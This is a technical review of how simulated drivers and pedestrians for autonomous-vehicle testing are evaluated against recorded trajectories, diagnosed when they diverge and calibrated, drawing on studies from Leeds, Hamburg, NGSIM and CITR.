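In the recordings, the car with a clear lead went first. All three models reproduced this pattern almost perfectly, with R² above 0.99, where 1 is an exact match. One of them predicts each car's movement without considering any other car, so getting the order right is poor evidence that a model captures interaction. Distance and speed determine the order when one car has a clear lead, so encounters in which both cars would arrive at nearly the same time are more informative.

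A motorway driver can change lane to make room for a merging car. Srinivasan and colleagues counted two cars as in conflict if they would reach the merging point within a second of each other. Five seconds before the merge on US-101, the less congested of the two motorways, human drivers were significantly more likely to change lane if there was a conflict (p = 0.037). None of the models showed a significant difference, including the one with the lowest root mean square error (RMSE).

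The human result is weak, however, because the team tested five time windows on each of two motorways and only one of the ten results was significant. If courtesy had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one would still be significant about 40% of the time. The models' shortage of lane changes near slip roads is better established than their lack of courtesy.

To check collision avoidance, the team added a 0.3-metre margin around every vehicle and counted how often the resulting boxes overlapped. Overlaps occurred in under 1% of interactions, but in ordinary motorway driving all three models generally had more than the human drivers did. Near slip roads on the congested I-80, the model with the lowest RMSE did badly, while the model that ignores other cars was about as safe as one that explicitly checks its predictions for collisions.

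Some of the models' overlaps may come from log replay, because the surrounding cars followed their recorded paths and could not make room. NGSIM's false collisions probably inflate the human collision count too. Neither effect changes the main finding that the ranking by RMSE did not match the ranking by safety.

### Pedestrians and drivers at a zebra crossing in Leeds

Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025), in *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, modelled the pedestrian and the driver together. They used recordings of a zebra crossing without signals in Leeds, where pedestrians cross one lane of traffic at a time. To isolate encounters between one pedestrian and one car, they kept a single direction of travel for each, which left 311 pedestrians and 49,167 vehicles. Only 77 pairs met their conditions, and 34 of those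 encounters lasted the required 6 seconds. This minimum duration probably excluded many encounters in which the driver did not slow down, because a car at 30 km/h covers the last 25 metres in 3 seconds.

The simulated pedestrian and driver learn by trial and error, each adapting to the other. The pedestrian earns 40 points for getting across and the driver earns 40 for getting past the crossing, minus half a point for every second taken. Both lose 40 for a collision. The driver also loses 30 for entering the last 5 metres before the crossing without giving way to a pedestrian near the kerb. The pedestrian earns a little for moving forward and loses a little for walking on the road outside the crossing.

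The team trained four versions. In the simplest, both road users see perfectly and change speed at will. The second limits vision. Each road user misjudges the other's position, by more at greater distances, and combines successive glimpses into a best estimate. The pedestrian also chooses where to look and sees less clearly away from the centre of gaze. The third version limits movement. The pedestrian can change speed only from one step to the next, which takes effort, and the driver's acceleration builds up gradually. The fourth limits both vision and movement.

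People differ in eyesight and reactions, but each person appears in the recordings only once, so Wang and colleagues estimated how the limits vary across the population. Eight numbers describe the mean and spread of four traits, and the simulation draws each person's values from these distributions. The team chose the eight numbers by searching for the best likelihood score on 2-second stretches of the recordings.

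For comparison, they trained small networks by behaviour cloning on the same 34 encounters. They then started every model from the recorded positions and speeds, ran it through each full encounter, and calculated its negative log-likelihood (NLL) and displacement errors. Lower is better on all three measures.

| Model | NLL | Average displacement error | Final displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|
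| Behaviour cloning | 3.92 | 5.92 m | 11.54 m |
| No limits | 3.57 | 5.17 m | 11.79 m |
| Limited vision | 3.28 | 4.60 m | 11.36 m |
| Limited movement | 3.19 | 5.61 m | 9.41 m |
| Limited vision and movement | 2.42 | 2.87 m | 5.41 m |

The full model scored best on every measure. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how likely the simulations are under the distribution of the recordings, so a model can score well on it even if its behaviour varies too little. But the full model also scored best on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for pedestrian speed, vehicle speed, distance and projected post-encroachment time (PET).

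The two versions without limits on movement failed because pedestrians could walk fast without penalty, so they hurried across ahead of every car and no driver ever had to give way. With limited movement alone, some cars went first and some drivers yielded, but those drivers braked too early and too hard. Wang and colleagues suggest that drivers with perfect vision were overconfident about what the pedestrian would do. Despite the improvement in behaviour, this version had a worse average displacement error than either version without limits on movement.

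Pedestrians in the full model also learned to look towards an approaching car, although they received no reward for looking. Pedestrians in the version that limited only their vision did not, presumably because they could always dash across and so had little need to check. The cloned drivers sometimes stopped after passing the crossing, or stopped for a pedestrian who had already reached the other side.

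Even in the full model, the simulated pedestrian usually went first in encounters where the real car had. When a simulated car went first, it drove more aggressively than the real one. Simulated drivers started braking slightly early, about 15 metres from the crossing, and simulated drivers and pedestrians were both slower overall than real ones. An AV tested with these pedestrians would meet too few who wait for it to pass.

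The real crossing is also raised and works as a speed bump, so some of the slowing in the recordings may have nothing to do with pedestrians. The team tried adding a bump to the simulation, but the simulated drivers either ignored it or stopped in front of it.

The figures in the table come from the same 34 encounters the team used to fit the models. When the team refitted all the models on two thirds of the 2-second stretches and tested them on the rest, in three rounds, the ranking did not change. That supports the ranking, though stretches of one encounter may have been in both the fitting and test sets. The comparison with cloning shows that built-in human limits help when data are scarce, but 34 encounters are too few for a fair test of cloning in general, because the network has to learn everything from examples.

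### The start and end of a speed adjustment

At a junction, one driver often slows down or speeds up to fit in with another. Hu and colleagues, who train a model of human drivers on the INTERACTION recordings, measure how long this adjustment lasts, and the time to collision (TTC) and relative speed at its start and end. Relative speed is positive when the cars are approaching each other. The starting values describe the danger a driver responds to, and the final values describe the margin the driver accepts.

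They compared their model with SMART at one American junction. The displacement errors were almost the same, averaging 0.57 metres for their model and 0.59 for SMART, with final errors of 0.98 and 1.05 metres. The distributions of the five interaction measures differed much more. The table gives their Jensen–Shannon divergence from the recordings (lower is better).

| Measure | SMART | Hu and colleagues, imitation only | Hu and colleagues, full model |
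|---|---|---|---|
| TTC at the start | 0.044 | 0.121 | 0.013 |
| Relative speed at the start | 0.053 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Duration of the adjustment | 0.423 | 0.717 | 0.254 |
| TTC at the end | 0.057 | 0.133 | 0.025 |
| Relative speed at the end | 0.214 | 0.657 | 0.028 |

The two systems differ most in relative speed at the end of an encounter, where SMART's divergence is nearly eight times as large as the other system's. Two simulated cars can stay within about half a metre of their recorded paths on average and still be closing on each other at the wrong speed when the encounter ends.

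This is good evidence that displacement error misses something, but weaker evidence that the new model is better. Hu and colleagues rewarded their model during training for matching the recorded frequencies of these interaction measures. Before that training, when it had only imitated recordings, it scored worse than SMART on all five measures. SMART also ran with placeholder map data, which may have worsened its scores. Because the scores compare pooled distributions, they do not show whether the right driver made the right adjustment.

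Even the full model matches the duration of the adjustment poorly, partly because it can react to cars that a real driver could not see. In encounters where something blocked the driver's view, hiding the blocked cars from the model made the duration more realistic, cutting its divergence from 0.646 to 0.317. The divergence for TTC at the end hardly changed, from 0.149 to 0.144.

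## Why simulated and recorded road users diverge

A poor score shows that a simulated driver or pedestrian behaves differently from the real one, but not which part of the model causes the difference. Johora and Müller's shared-space study is useful for finding causes because its simulated road users followed almost the right paths but with the wrong timing.

### Right paths, wrong times

Johora and Müller simulated 117 recorded conflicts from a street in Hamburg. The simulated paths closely match the real ones, but the positions at each moment do not. Johora and Müller attribute this to the simulated road users moving at different speeds and keeping larger safety distances than the real ones.

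| Road users | Recorded mean speed | Simulated mean speed | Recorded standard deviation | Simulated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1.27 | 2.78 | 1.01 | 2.97 |
| Pedestrians | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

The simulated cars were on average 2.2 times as fast as the real ones, and the simulated pedestrians 1.7 times as fast. The study gives these speeds without a unit. They are probably in metres per half-second, the time step of the recording, because the real pedestrians' average of 0.50 would be less than half the normal walking pace if it were in metres per second. *On Intercultural Transferability and Calibration of Heterogeneous Shared Space Motion Models* (Johora and Müller, 2022) also appears to use this unit for speed differences on the same street. If so, the real cars averaged 9 km/h and the simulated ones 20 km/h, the speed limit there. In that case, some simulated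 drivers must have exceeded the limit, since others stopped for pedestrians.

The simulated speeds varied about three times as much as the real ones, as expected of road users who either go at full speed or stop. In one scene, where a driver gives way to three pedestrians, the simulated driver braked and accelerated more sharply than the real one.

Because of the speed differences, some simulated pairs passed each other without coming into conflict. Johora and Müller therefore ran each simulation from five time steps before the recorded scene to five steps after it. The extra time gives the road users more chance to meet, but it does not correct their speeds.

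The two causes are plausible, but Johora and Müller inferred them by comparing the simulation output with the recordings. They did not change speed and safety distance separately, so the study does not show how much each contributed. The two effects may partly cancel out, because a higher speed puts a simulated road user ahead of the real one and a larger safety distance holds it back.

### The part of the model behind each cause

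**Desired speed.** In this model, a pedestrian who decides to go first walks at maximum speed, while a driver who carries on keeps the previous speed. The pedestrian rule by itself raises pedestrians' average speed. In *Agent-Based Modeling for Predicting Pedestrian Trajectories Around an Autonomous Vehicle*, Prédhumeau, Mancheva and colleagues (2022) found a similar fault in their own model, which drew each pedestrian's preferred speed at random from a general distribution. In three of their four kinds of encounter, the speed error stayed almost constant at longer prediction horizons, so they concluded that most of it came from the walking speed assigned at the start.

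In the model, a driver who gives way as a courtesy halves the car's speed at each time step. If a step lasts half a second, a car travelling at 20 km/h loses 10 km/h in the first one. This is a deceleration of 5.6 m/s², close to an emergency stop, and the car stops within 3 metres. A driver braking gently at 2 m/s² would need nearly 8 metres. The later, calibrated version of the model uses a smoother rule at longer distances, but it still starts braking twice as hard as a steady stop would require.

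In the social force model, the range of the repulsive force matters more than its strength. With Helbing and Molnár's published values, the force at a distance of one metre is 0.25 m/s². Doubling the strength raises it to 0.5 m/s², while doubling the range raises it to 1.3 m/s². A range that is slightly too long pushes people apart while they are still far from each other. In Johora and Müller's model, this force acts between pedestrians, between cars, and from cars on pedestrians, but not from pedestrians on cars. The excess distance between cars and pedestrians must therefore come from the pedestrians' behaviour, the drivers' rules for giving way, or both.

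Repulsive forces can also bend a simulated pedestrian's path. Prédhumeau and colleagues found that pedestrians in a plain social force model swerve when a car approaches from the side, whereas real pedestrians mostly walk straight and change speed. They attribute the difference to using a single set of force parameters for every kind of encounter.

Johora and Müller model the decision to yield as a game whose scores depend on whether a driver is dealing with fewer than two other road users and has given way fewer than three times. They chose both thresholds by trial and error, and their program randomly generates the number of times a driver has given way. They did not publish the twelve adjustments to the scores because they had too few real encounters to determine them. They also express "considerable doubt" about the values in more complex scenes.

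The game also leaves out a common kind of hesitation. *A discrete choice model for solving conflict situations between pedestrians and vehicles*, which studied the same street, reports that drivers and pedestrians often give way to each other at the same time. With the game's basic scores, a pedestrian always walks on once the driver has chosen to slow down. A central program organises each game, so neither side can misread the other.

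**Identical parameters.** When several pedestrians face one driver in the game, they all take the same action. Johansson, Helbing and Shukla (2008), in *Specification of a Microscopic Pedestrian Model by Evolutionary Adjustment*, fitted the social force model to video from Budapest and Stuttgart using one set of interaction parameters for everybody. After 1.5 seconds, the simulated pedestrians were off by 39% of the distance walked, compared with 66% for simulated pedestrians who kept a constant velocity. Both averages cover only the middle 30% of the errors, to exclude unusual behaviour. Johansson and colleagues attribute the remaining error mainly to differences between people.

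Their own results support that only weakly. They cut the error from 60% to 39% by making the force depend on how fast two people approach each other, so the form of the model matters a great deal, and they never tried individual interaction parameters. Johora and colleagues went further and sorted pedestrians into two or three groups with separate parameters. Compared with using one set for everyone, this reduced the average position error for pedestrians by 1% in the HBS dataset, 5% in CITR and 9% in DUT. The gains are modest partly because each pedestrian already had an individual desired speed taken from the recording.

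Simulated road users can diverge from recorded ones because they perceive their surroundings perfectly. Johora and Müller's road users know the exact position of everyone within a 180-degree field of view and respond without delay. *A discrete choice model* assumes that a real person takes 1.5 seconds to notice a conflict, decide and act. At 20 km/h, a simulated driver who responds at once would therefore start braking about 8 metres too early. Simulated drivers with perfect vision also braked too early in the Leeds zebra-crossing study.

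### How errors accumulate

A constant speed error e or a constant acceleration error a produces the following position error after time t:

$$\Delta x = e\,t, \qquad \Delta x = \frac{1}{2}\,a\,t^2$$

In the Hamburg study, simulated cars were on average about 3 m/s faster than recorded ones, and simulated pedestrians about 0.7 m/s faster. If these differences were constant, a simulated car would be 15 metres ahead of the recorded one after 5 seconds, and a simulated pedestrian 3.4 metres ahead.

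Even a brief error in acceleration has lasting effects on a simulated car's speed and position. Long, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-scale Car-following Model Calibration for Corridor Based on Trajectory*, work through an acceleration error of 0.2 that lasts for a single time step. The speed stays wrong by 0.2 afterwards, so the position error keeps growing. With one-second steps, it reaches 2.2 metres ten steps later. Long and colleagues also show that errors spread back through a line of cars, because each driver's error depends partly on the errors of the car in front.

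Acceleration errors that keep changing sign partly cancel out. If a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² is redrawn independently every tenth of a second, the position error after 5 seconds has a standard deviation of 1.0 metre. A constant error of 0.5 m/s² over the same period produces a position error of 6.3 metres.

When real drivers depart from a car-following formula, the departures tend to persist. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, fitted two versions of the Intelligent Driver Model with built-in randomness to repeated drives by 11 people. Both versions produced too narrow a range of trajectories and missed persistent disturbances. *Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration* (2026) warns that ignoring what the formula leaves unexplained makes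 later simulations overconfident.

Some divergence is unavoidable because a driver who follows the same car twice does not drive identically both times. Researchers can separate this variation from lasting differences between drivers if they have repeated recordings of each driver. Most trajectory datasets don't allow this because each person usually appears only once.

Position errors need not keep growing if the model corrects for them. Under the Intelligent Driver Model, a simulated driver whose time headway is 0.3 seconds too long settles about 6 metres too far back at 20 m/s and stays there while the car ahead keeps a steady speed. A simulated pedestrian crossing an open space isn't following anyone, so an error in walking speed produces a position error that grows until the pedestrian arrives or has to react to somebody.

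Neural networks trained by behaviour cloning also diverge because they learn from recorded situations, but in closed-loop simulation they have to predict from situations that their own earlier outputs created. *Flow-ERD* (2026) describes how small errors lead the network into situations that the recordings do not contain, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. For example, Wang and colleagues started a simulated car in an abnormal state, and the network let it drift into the oncoming lane. When they steered the network away from moves likely to cause collisions, the car returned to the middle of its own lane.

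### One early decision about who goes first

In a hypothetical example, a pedestrian is about to step into the path of a car that is 15 metres away and travelling at 5 m/s. In the recording, the driver slows to 2.5 m/s and the pedestrian crosses at 1.2 m/s. In the simulation, the driver continues at 5 m/s and the pedestrian waits 3.9 seconds for the 4.5-metre car to pass completely. If the recorded driver slows instantly, the simulated pedestrian is by then 4.7 metres behind the recorded one, and the simulated car is nearly 10 metres ahead of the recorded car.

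If the simulated pedestrian waits for a car that the recorded pedestrian crossed in front of, the simulated one can end up 4.7 metres behind. Both then walk at the same speed, so the gap remains until the recorded pedestrian arrives. Even if the model's desired speed and forces were perfect, that one choice would produce the whole error. It also affects later encounters, because the simulated car reaches the next pedestrian several seconds earlier than the recorded car did, perhaps while that person is still on the pavement, which may change who goes first there too.

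A very small error in speed can make simulated road users diverge from recorded ones. Johora and Müller's game includes a yes-or-no factor for whether the other road user is moving slower than a "normal" speed, so a pedestrian who walks slightly faster than that threshold instead of slightly slower can change the driver's decision.

A simulated road user who decides differently from the recorded one is not always wrong. Prédhumeau and colleagues saw one real pedestrian run in front of a car and another stop for it in the same kind of situation. They also point out that if the real pedestrian stopped, scoring by position gives a simulated pedestrian who walks into the car a lower error than one who runs across safely, because the one who was hit stayed closer to the real person.

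### Replacing one part at a time

Researchers can find which part of a model causes the mismatch by rerunning the same scene with one part's output replaced by the recorded value and measuring how much the error falls.

| Replaced by the recording | Still simulated | Likely cause if the error falls a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | one road user's path, speed and decisions | errors passed on by other road users |
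| Path | speed along the path | range of repulsion |
| Speed profile | path | desired speed or braking rule |
| Yielding decision | path and speed, given who goes first | the rule for giving way |

The most common of these tests replaces the simulated neighbours with recorded ones. In 2008, Johansson and colleagues simulated one pedestrian for 1.5 seconds while everyone else moved as recorded. Johora and colleagues do the same when they fit parameters to individual pedestrians. Prédhumeau and colleagues keep the vehicle on its recorded trajectory because, if both road users adapted, nobody could tell whether the pedestrian model or the simulated car's acceleration had made a pedestrian run. In log replay like this, the recorded road users can't react to the simulated one, so the runs should be short.

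If a real driver stopped for a pedestrian, the recorded speed profile includes that stop, so using the profile in the simulation also corrects the simulated driver's yielding decision. A researcher who suspects that the desired speed causes the divergence should therefore replace only that value first, estimating it from the recording. Johansson and colleagues use each pedestrian's highest recorded speed, which a short dash can inflate. Johora and colleagues average a pedestrian's speeds above 0.8 m/s, and for a car they take the mean speed plus half a standard deviation. The car formula underestimates the desired speed if the driver spent most of the recording waiting for people.

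A researcher can test the yielding decision by fixing who goes first and letting the model compute the movements. Johora and Müller ran a cruder test, simulating one scene without the game that decides who yields. All the cars swerved instead of stopping, and some pedestrians went back and forth. The forces alone evidently could not handle that scene, but one scene cannot show how often the game produces the wrong decision.

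The results of these tests are not simply additive, because the parts affect one another. The table below uses the mean speeds from the Hamburg study, read as metres per half-second, for a car 20 metres and a pedestrian 5 metres from the point where their paths cross.

| Speeds used | Pedestrian arrives | Car arrives | First to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both recorded | 5.0 s | 7.9 s | pedestrian, by 2.9 s |
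| Both simulated | 3.0 s | 3.6 s | pedestrian, by 0.6 s |
| Recorded pedestrian, simulated car | 5.0 s | 3.6 s | car, by 1.4 s |
| Simulated pedestrian, recorded car | 3.0 s | 7.9 s | pedestrian, by 4.9 s |

Errors in a simulation can cancel out. If the simulated car and pedestrian are both too fast, the pedestrian may still arrive first, as in the recording. Correcting only the pedestrian's speed can then put the car first, so a sensible correction makes the simulation look worse. It is safer to test each part twice, first by replacing it with recorded data in the full simulation, then by simulating only that part while everything else follows the recording. If the two tests give different estimates of how much the part matters, the causes interact.

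Trajectories do not show what a person noticed, so researchers cannot set a simulated road user's perception from the recording. They can only add a reaction delay or, as Hu and colleagues did, hide vehicles that are blocked from the simulated driver's view, and check whether the simulation then matches the recording better. Individual differences are also hard to test, because parameters fitted to one short encounter can compensate for errors elsewhere in the model.

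### Splitting the error along and across the path

Even without rerunning anything, researchers can get a first indication of the cause by splitting each displacement in two. *Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2020) describes the calculation. It treats the recorded path as a line without times and projects the simulated and recorded positions onto it. If s is the distance travelled along that line and n the sideways distance from it, then at each moment

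$$e_{\text{along}} = \left|s^{\text{sim}}-s^{\text{rec}}\right|, \qquad e_{\text{across}} = \left|n^{\text{sim}}\right|$$

Error along the path mostly reflects timing, and error across it reflects steering. If a simulated pedestrian follows the recorded path too fast, all of the error is along the path.

Models usually make larger errors in a car's timing than in its position across the road. Girase, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Physically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, compared five systems for predicting vehicle movements on recordings from Boston and Singapore. Their own system had an average error of 1.82 metres along the path and 0.51 metres across it. For all five, the error along the path was between three and four times as large. Roads largely determine where a car goes, so a model has more room for error in predicting when the car gets there. Pedestrians in an open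 space have no lane to follow, so models may make larger errors across their paths.

It also helps to keep the sign of the error along the path, which the formula removes, because it shows whether the simulated road user is ahead of or behind the recorded one. An error that grows steadily from the start suggests a wrong desired speed, while one that appears only when the driver slows down suggests a faulty braking rule. If the simulated car is ahead of the recorded car and the simulated pedestrian is behind the recorded pedestrian, the two have probably passed in the wrong order.

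Splitting the error into parts along and across the recorded path can mislead when a decision changes the path. If a pedestrian walks behind a car instead of waiting for it, the error appears across the path, although its cause is a decision about who goes first. The split is also undefined while the real pedestrian stands still, because the recorded path then has no direction, and it is ambiguous when a pedestrian steps back and covers the same stretch twice. In these cases, rerunning the scene with the yielding decision set to match the recording is a more reliable test.

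## Calibrating a model to recorded behaviour

If simulated drivers brake too late or keep too much distance, a researcher can often correct them by changing the model's parameters. Johora and Müller set some of their parameters by trial and error, and their simulated cars drove more than twice as fast as the real ones. Calibration instead searches systematically for the values that best fit the recordings. The researcher has to decide which parameters to adjust, which measure to fit and how to search, and then test the fitted model on recordings that the search did not use.

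### Choosing the parameters

Each extra parameter makes the search longer, and a sensitivity analysis shows which ones barely affect the result. Under the Intelligent Driver Model with its published values, a driver following another car at a steady 15 m/s (54 km/h) keeps a gap of about 26.5 metres. Raising the time headway from 1.6 to 1.8 seconds adds 3.1 metres, while lowering the desired speed from 120 to 100 km/h adds only 0.6 metres. Recordings of slow traffic therefore constrain headway much more tightly than desired speed. A search that fits both may end with the desired speed at one of the limits the researcher has set, such as 36 or 120 km/h in *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025).

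Changing one parameter at a time misses those that matter only in combination. In 2026 Punzo, Iannelli and colleagues, in *How do human factors affect the explanatory power of driver models?*, used the total sensitivity index, which covers both effects:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}\left(Y \mid \text{all factors except } i\right)\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here Y is the model's error. The numerator measures how much the error varies when every parameter except i is fixed, averaged over many settings of the others. If the index is close to zero, the researcher can fix parameter i at any reasonable value and leave it out of the search.

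Two parameters can also both have a large effect on a model's behaviour and still be impossible to tell apart. At 15 m/s, a minimum gap of 2 metres with a headway of 1.6 seconds gives the same following distance as a minimum gap of 5 metres with a headway of 1.4 seconds. The distances differ only at other speeds. In a queue moving at 5 m/s, for example, the second combination leaves 2 metres more. A recording at one steady speed cannot separate the two, which is why Punzo and colleagues kept only long recordings that covered enough kinds of driving.

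Yang and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their pedestrian model by tuning 12 parameters by hand while watching simulated pedestrians, then letting the search adjust only seven of them. The search adjusted how quickly each repulsive force fades with distance but left the force's strength at its hand-tuned value. This makes the fit more stable, but any mistake in the fixed strengths remains in the model.

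### Why to fit spacing and not speed alone

For a driver following another car, a researcher can fit the simulated speed, the spacing to the car ahead, or both. Suppose the gap should be 26.5 metres at 15 m/s, but the simulated driver is 0.1 m/s too fast. The speed error is less than 1% and looks negligible on a graph of speed. If nothing corrects it, the car is 6 metres too close after a minute, which is almost a quarter of the gap.

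Punzo and Montanino (2016), in *Speed or spacing?*, worked out why the two targets behave so differently. A car's position error is the running total of its speed errors. If ε is the speed error at each of N steps of length Δt, the sum of squared position errors is

$$\Delta t^2\left[\sum_{k=1}^{N}(N-k+1)\,\varepsilon_k^2 \;+\; 2\sum_{k<i}(N-i+1)\,\varepsilon_k\,\varepsilon_i\right]$$

A fit to speed minimises only the sum of ε². The first term here also multiplies each squared error by the number of steps that remain, so earlier errors count for more. The second term is positive when two speed errors have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. A fit to spacing therefore depends on when the errors happen, while a fit to speed does not.

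Two simulated drivers can have the same root mean square error (RMSE) in speed but different RMSEs in spacing. Suppose one drives 1 m/s slower than the recorded driver for 5 seconds, then 1 m/s faster for 5 seconds. The gap to the vehicle ahead grows 5 metres too long and then returns to the recorded value. The other driver makes the same two errors, but the second begins a minute after the first began, so the gap stays 5 metres too long for 55 seconds. Over 100 seconds, both drivers have a speed RMSE of 0.32 m/s, but their spacing RMSEs are 0.9 and 3.8 metres.

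Punzo and Montanino tested the argument on 2,037 trajectories from a cleaned version of the NGSIM recordings of the I-80 motorway. They fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to each trajectory twice, once on spacing and once on speed, and measured the error in the other quantity each time. Fitting spacing made the speed error 9% larger, on average, than the smallest the model could achieve, while fitting speed made the spacing error 63% larger. They used the same trajectories for fitting and checking, so the result shows that spacing is the safer target to fit, but not how well the model predicts new driving. *Calibrating microscopic car following models for adaptive cruise control vehicles* (2020) describes the same asymmetry in earlier work and notes that many researchers still fit speed.

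Models with built-in randomness are an exception, because each run gives a different trajectory and the argument from a single best fit no longer applies directly. *On the calibration of stochastic car following models* (2023) compared the two targets for a random version of the Intelligent Driver Model, using 500 random seeds, and found neither clearly better.

It is less clear whether to fit spacing alone or spacing and speed together. In 2016 Punzo and Montanino warned that adding the two errors, even with equal weights, biases the result. Punzo, Zheng and Montanino (2021) later ranked every objective function they found in the literature and published a guideline in *About calibration of car-following dynamics of automated and human-driven vehicles*. Researchers who cite it have made different choices. *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation* fits the RMSE of spacing alone, while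 the 2026 study by Punzo, Iannelli and colleagues adds the normalised errors of spacing and speed. Both approaches avoid the main mistake of fitting speed alone.

The researcher also has to decide how much an error counts at different distances. *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (2008) gives an example. A simulated gap of 10 metres where the real one was 5 is an error of 100%, while an error of 5 metres in a gap of 100 metres is only 5%. Relative error thus concentrates on close following, and absolute error on long gaps at high speed. A mixed measure is a compromise, in which ⟨ ⟩ stands for the average over time:

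$$F_{\text{mix}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\langle s^{\text{rec}}\rangle}\left\langle\frac{\left(s^{\text{sim}}-s^{\text{rec}}\right)^2}{s^{\text{rec}}}\right\rangle}$$

For AV tests, relative or mixed error makes more sense than absolute error, because a few metres matter most when the cars are close.

Pedestrians have no car ahead to follow, so researchers usually fit pedestrian models to recorded positions. Prédhumeau and colleagues calculated six measures for every parameter setting they tried, including errors in position, speed, direction and closest distance to the vehicle. The best setting sometimes depended on the measure. They chose the setting with the lowest average displacement error, after rejecting any that made a pedestrian collide with the vehicle, since no pedestrian did so in the recordings.

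### Searching for the best values

With few parameters, a researcher can try every combination on a grid. Prédhumeau and colleagues tested three to six values for each of five parameters, which made 486 combinations. They simulated 16 recorded scenes five times with each combination, for 38,880 runs in total. This method finds the best combination on the grid, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A grid with three values for each of 24 parameters would have 282 billion combinations.

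Most researchers who calibrate such models therefore use a genetic algorithm. It starts with random parameter sets, runs the simulation with each and scores the results. It keeps the better sets as parents and makes new ones by swapping values between two parents (crossover) and changing a few values at random (mutation). It repeats the process with the new sets until the score stops improving or the time runs out. The method needs only a score for each set, so it works even when a tiny change in a parameter changes a pedestrian's decision and makes the error jump.

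A genetic algorithm can stop at a good parameter set without finding the best one. Punzo and colleagues checked for this by repeatedly fitting their most complicated model to the same trajectory. With 1,000 parameter sets in each generation, the search reached the same solution 95% of the time. This check takes little effort and also reveals parameters that trade off against each other, because repeated searches then end at different values with nearly the same score.

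Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulations because it needs far fewer runs than a genetic algorithm. After each run, it updates a statistical estimate of the score across the parameter values, including how uncertain that estimate is. It then chooses the next setting to try, favouring those with a good predicted score or high uncertainty. It generally works less well with dozens of parameters.

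### Fitting forces and decisions separately

Johora and colleagues calibrated a successor to Johora and Müller's Hamburg model on recordings from three shared spaces: HBS, from Hamburg; DUT, from a campus in Dalian; and CITR, from staged encounters in an Ohio car park. The model has about two dozen parameters. Some set repulsive forces and safety distances, and others set the scores in the game that decides who gives way.

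A genetic algorithm fitted the force and distance parameters separately from the game parameters. For forces and distances, it minimised the average distance between simulated and recorded positions. For the game in Hamburg, the researchers noted each road user's decision from the video. The algorithm's score rose by one point for every simulated decision that matched and fell by one for every decision that did not. Scoring decisions directly is sound because a simulated pedestrian who wrongly goes first can still stay close to the recorded path.

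The team found it too difficult to identify decisions from the DUT and CITR videos, so for those two sites they fitted the game to positions as well. A force can therefore compensate for a wrong decision there without the search detecting the error.

The team first looked for one set of values for all pedestrians at a site. They then fitted seven parameters, chosen by sensitivity analysis, to each pedestrian individually in log replay, and clustered the results to form groups. Finally, they fitted a set of values for each group. The table shows the average position error in metres, scaled for the length of the recording, for the version with the lowest pedestrian errors in DUT and CITR.

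| Dataset | Pedestrians, plain social force model | Pedestrians, one set of values | Pedestrians, groups | Cars, one set of values | Cars, with pedestrian groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBS | 1.12 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| DUT | 1.50 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 1.41 | 1.22 |
| CITR | 1.19 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 2.49 | 2.46 |

The team calibrated both models with the same algorithm at each site, so the comparison is fair to the plain social force model. That model also had an advantage, because its pedestrians met cars that followed their recorded paths, while pedestrians in the full model met simulated cars. In DUT the pedestrian error fell from 1.50 to 0.64 metres. About 93% of the improvement came from the better model of how pedestrians deal with cars, before the team introduced groups.

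The lower error did not make the simulated encounters in DUT safer. Johora and colleagues also measured the share of each pedestrian's trajectory that overlapped with a car. This index was 0.036 for both the plain social force model and the version with groups, although the position error had more than halved. With one set of values for everybody, it was slightly lower, at 0.030. The search minimised distance from the recorded path, and its score did not penalise overlap with cars.

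The simulated cars improved little. Their average error stayed between about 1.2 and 2.5 metres, partly because their speeds were off by 0.8 to 1.2 m/s on average. Johora and colleagues gave pedestrians several types but gave all drivers the same parameters, and they name different driving styles and speed profiles as the next things to add. This is a serious gap for AV testing because the AV has to deal with simulated drivers as well as pedestrians.

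### Overfitting and held-out tests

Johora and colleagues describe no held-out scenes. They apparently calculated the errors in the table on the same 159 scenes that they used for calibration, so the errors measure how well the model can be made to fit those scenes and are probably larger on new ones. The team also assigned each pedestrian to a group using that pedestrian's own recording, which gives the groups a further advantage. In a simulation of new people, whose groups are unknown, the simulator would have to assign groups at random, which would keep the variety but probably lose most of the gain in accuracy.

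Prédhumeau and colleagues set aside four of their 16 CITR scenes and divided the other 12 into three blocks. They fitted the model on two blocks and tested it on the third, repeating this until each block had served as the test.

| Test block | Margin for danger | Margin for risk | Time to collision that counts as imminent | Average displacement error on the test block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 m | 0.8 m | 3 s | 1.52 m |
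| 2 | 0.45 m | 1.4 m | 2 s | 1.25 m |
| 3 | 0.70 m | 0.8 m | 1 s | 1.58 m |

When the team swapped four scenes, the best values of the danger margin and the time to collision each moved from one end of the allowed range to the other, in opposite directions. Either the two trade off against each other, with a wider margin making up for a later reaction, or eight scenes are too few to determine them.

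Prédhumeau and colleagues kept the set of values with the lowest error on its test block. Each set was tested on a different block, so the chosen set may simply have had the easiest scenes. The four scenes held back from the start gave a fairer estimate, an average error of 1.39 metres. This is more than twice the 0.55 metres that Johora and colleagues report for the same dataset, but the figures are not comparable, because Johora and colleagues took each pedestrian's preferred speed from the recording and scaled their errors for length. Prédhumeau and colleagues did neither.

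The risk of overfitting grows with the number of parameters. Punzo and colleagues built 800 variants of the Intelligent Driver Model by adding layers for misperception, delayed reactions, anticipation and changes in driving style. They fitted every variant to each of 109 trajectories from the United States, Germany and Japan. Variants with more parameters fitted better. Adding one layer of each kind to their best basic model cut its normalised error by 81%, but two of these layers add ten parameters each, and the German trajectories last only 40 seconds on average.

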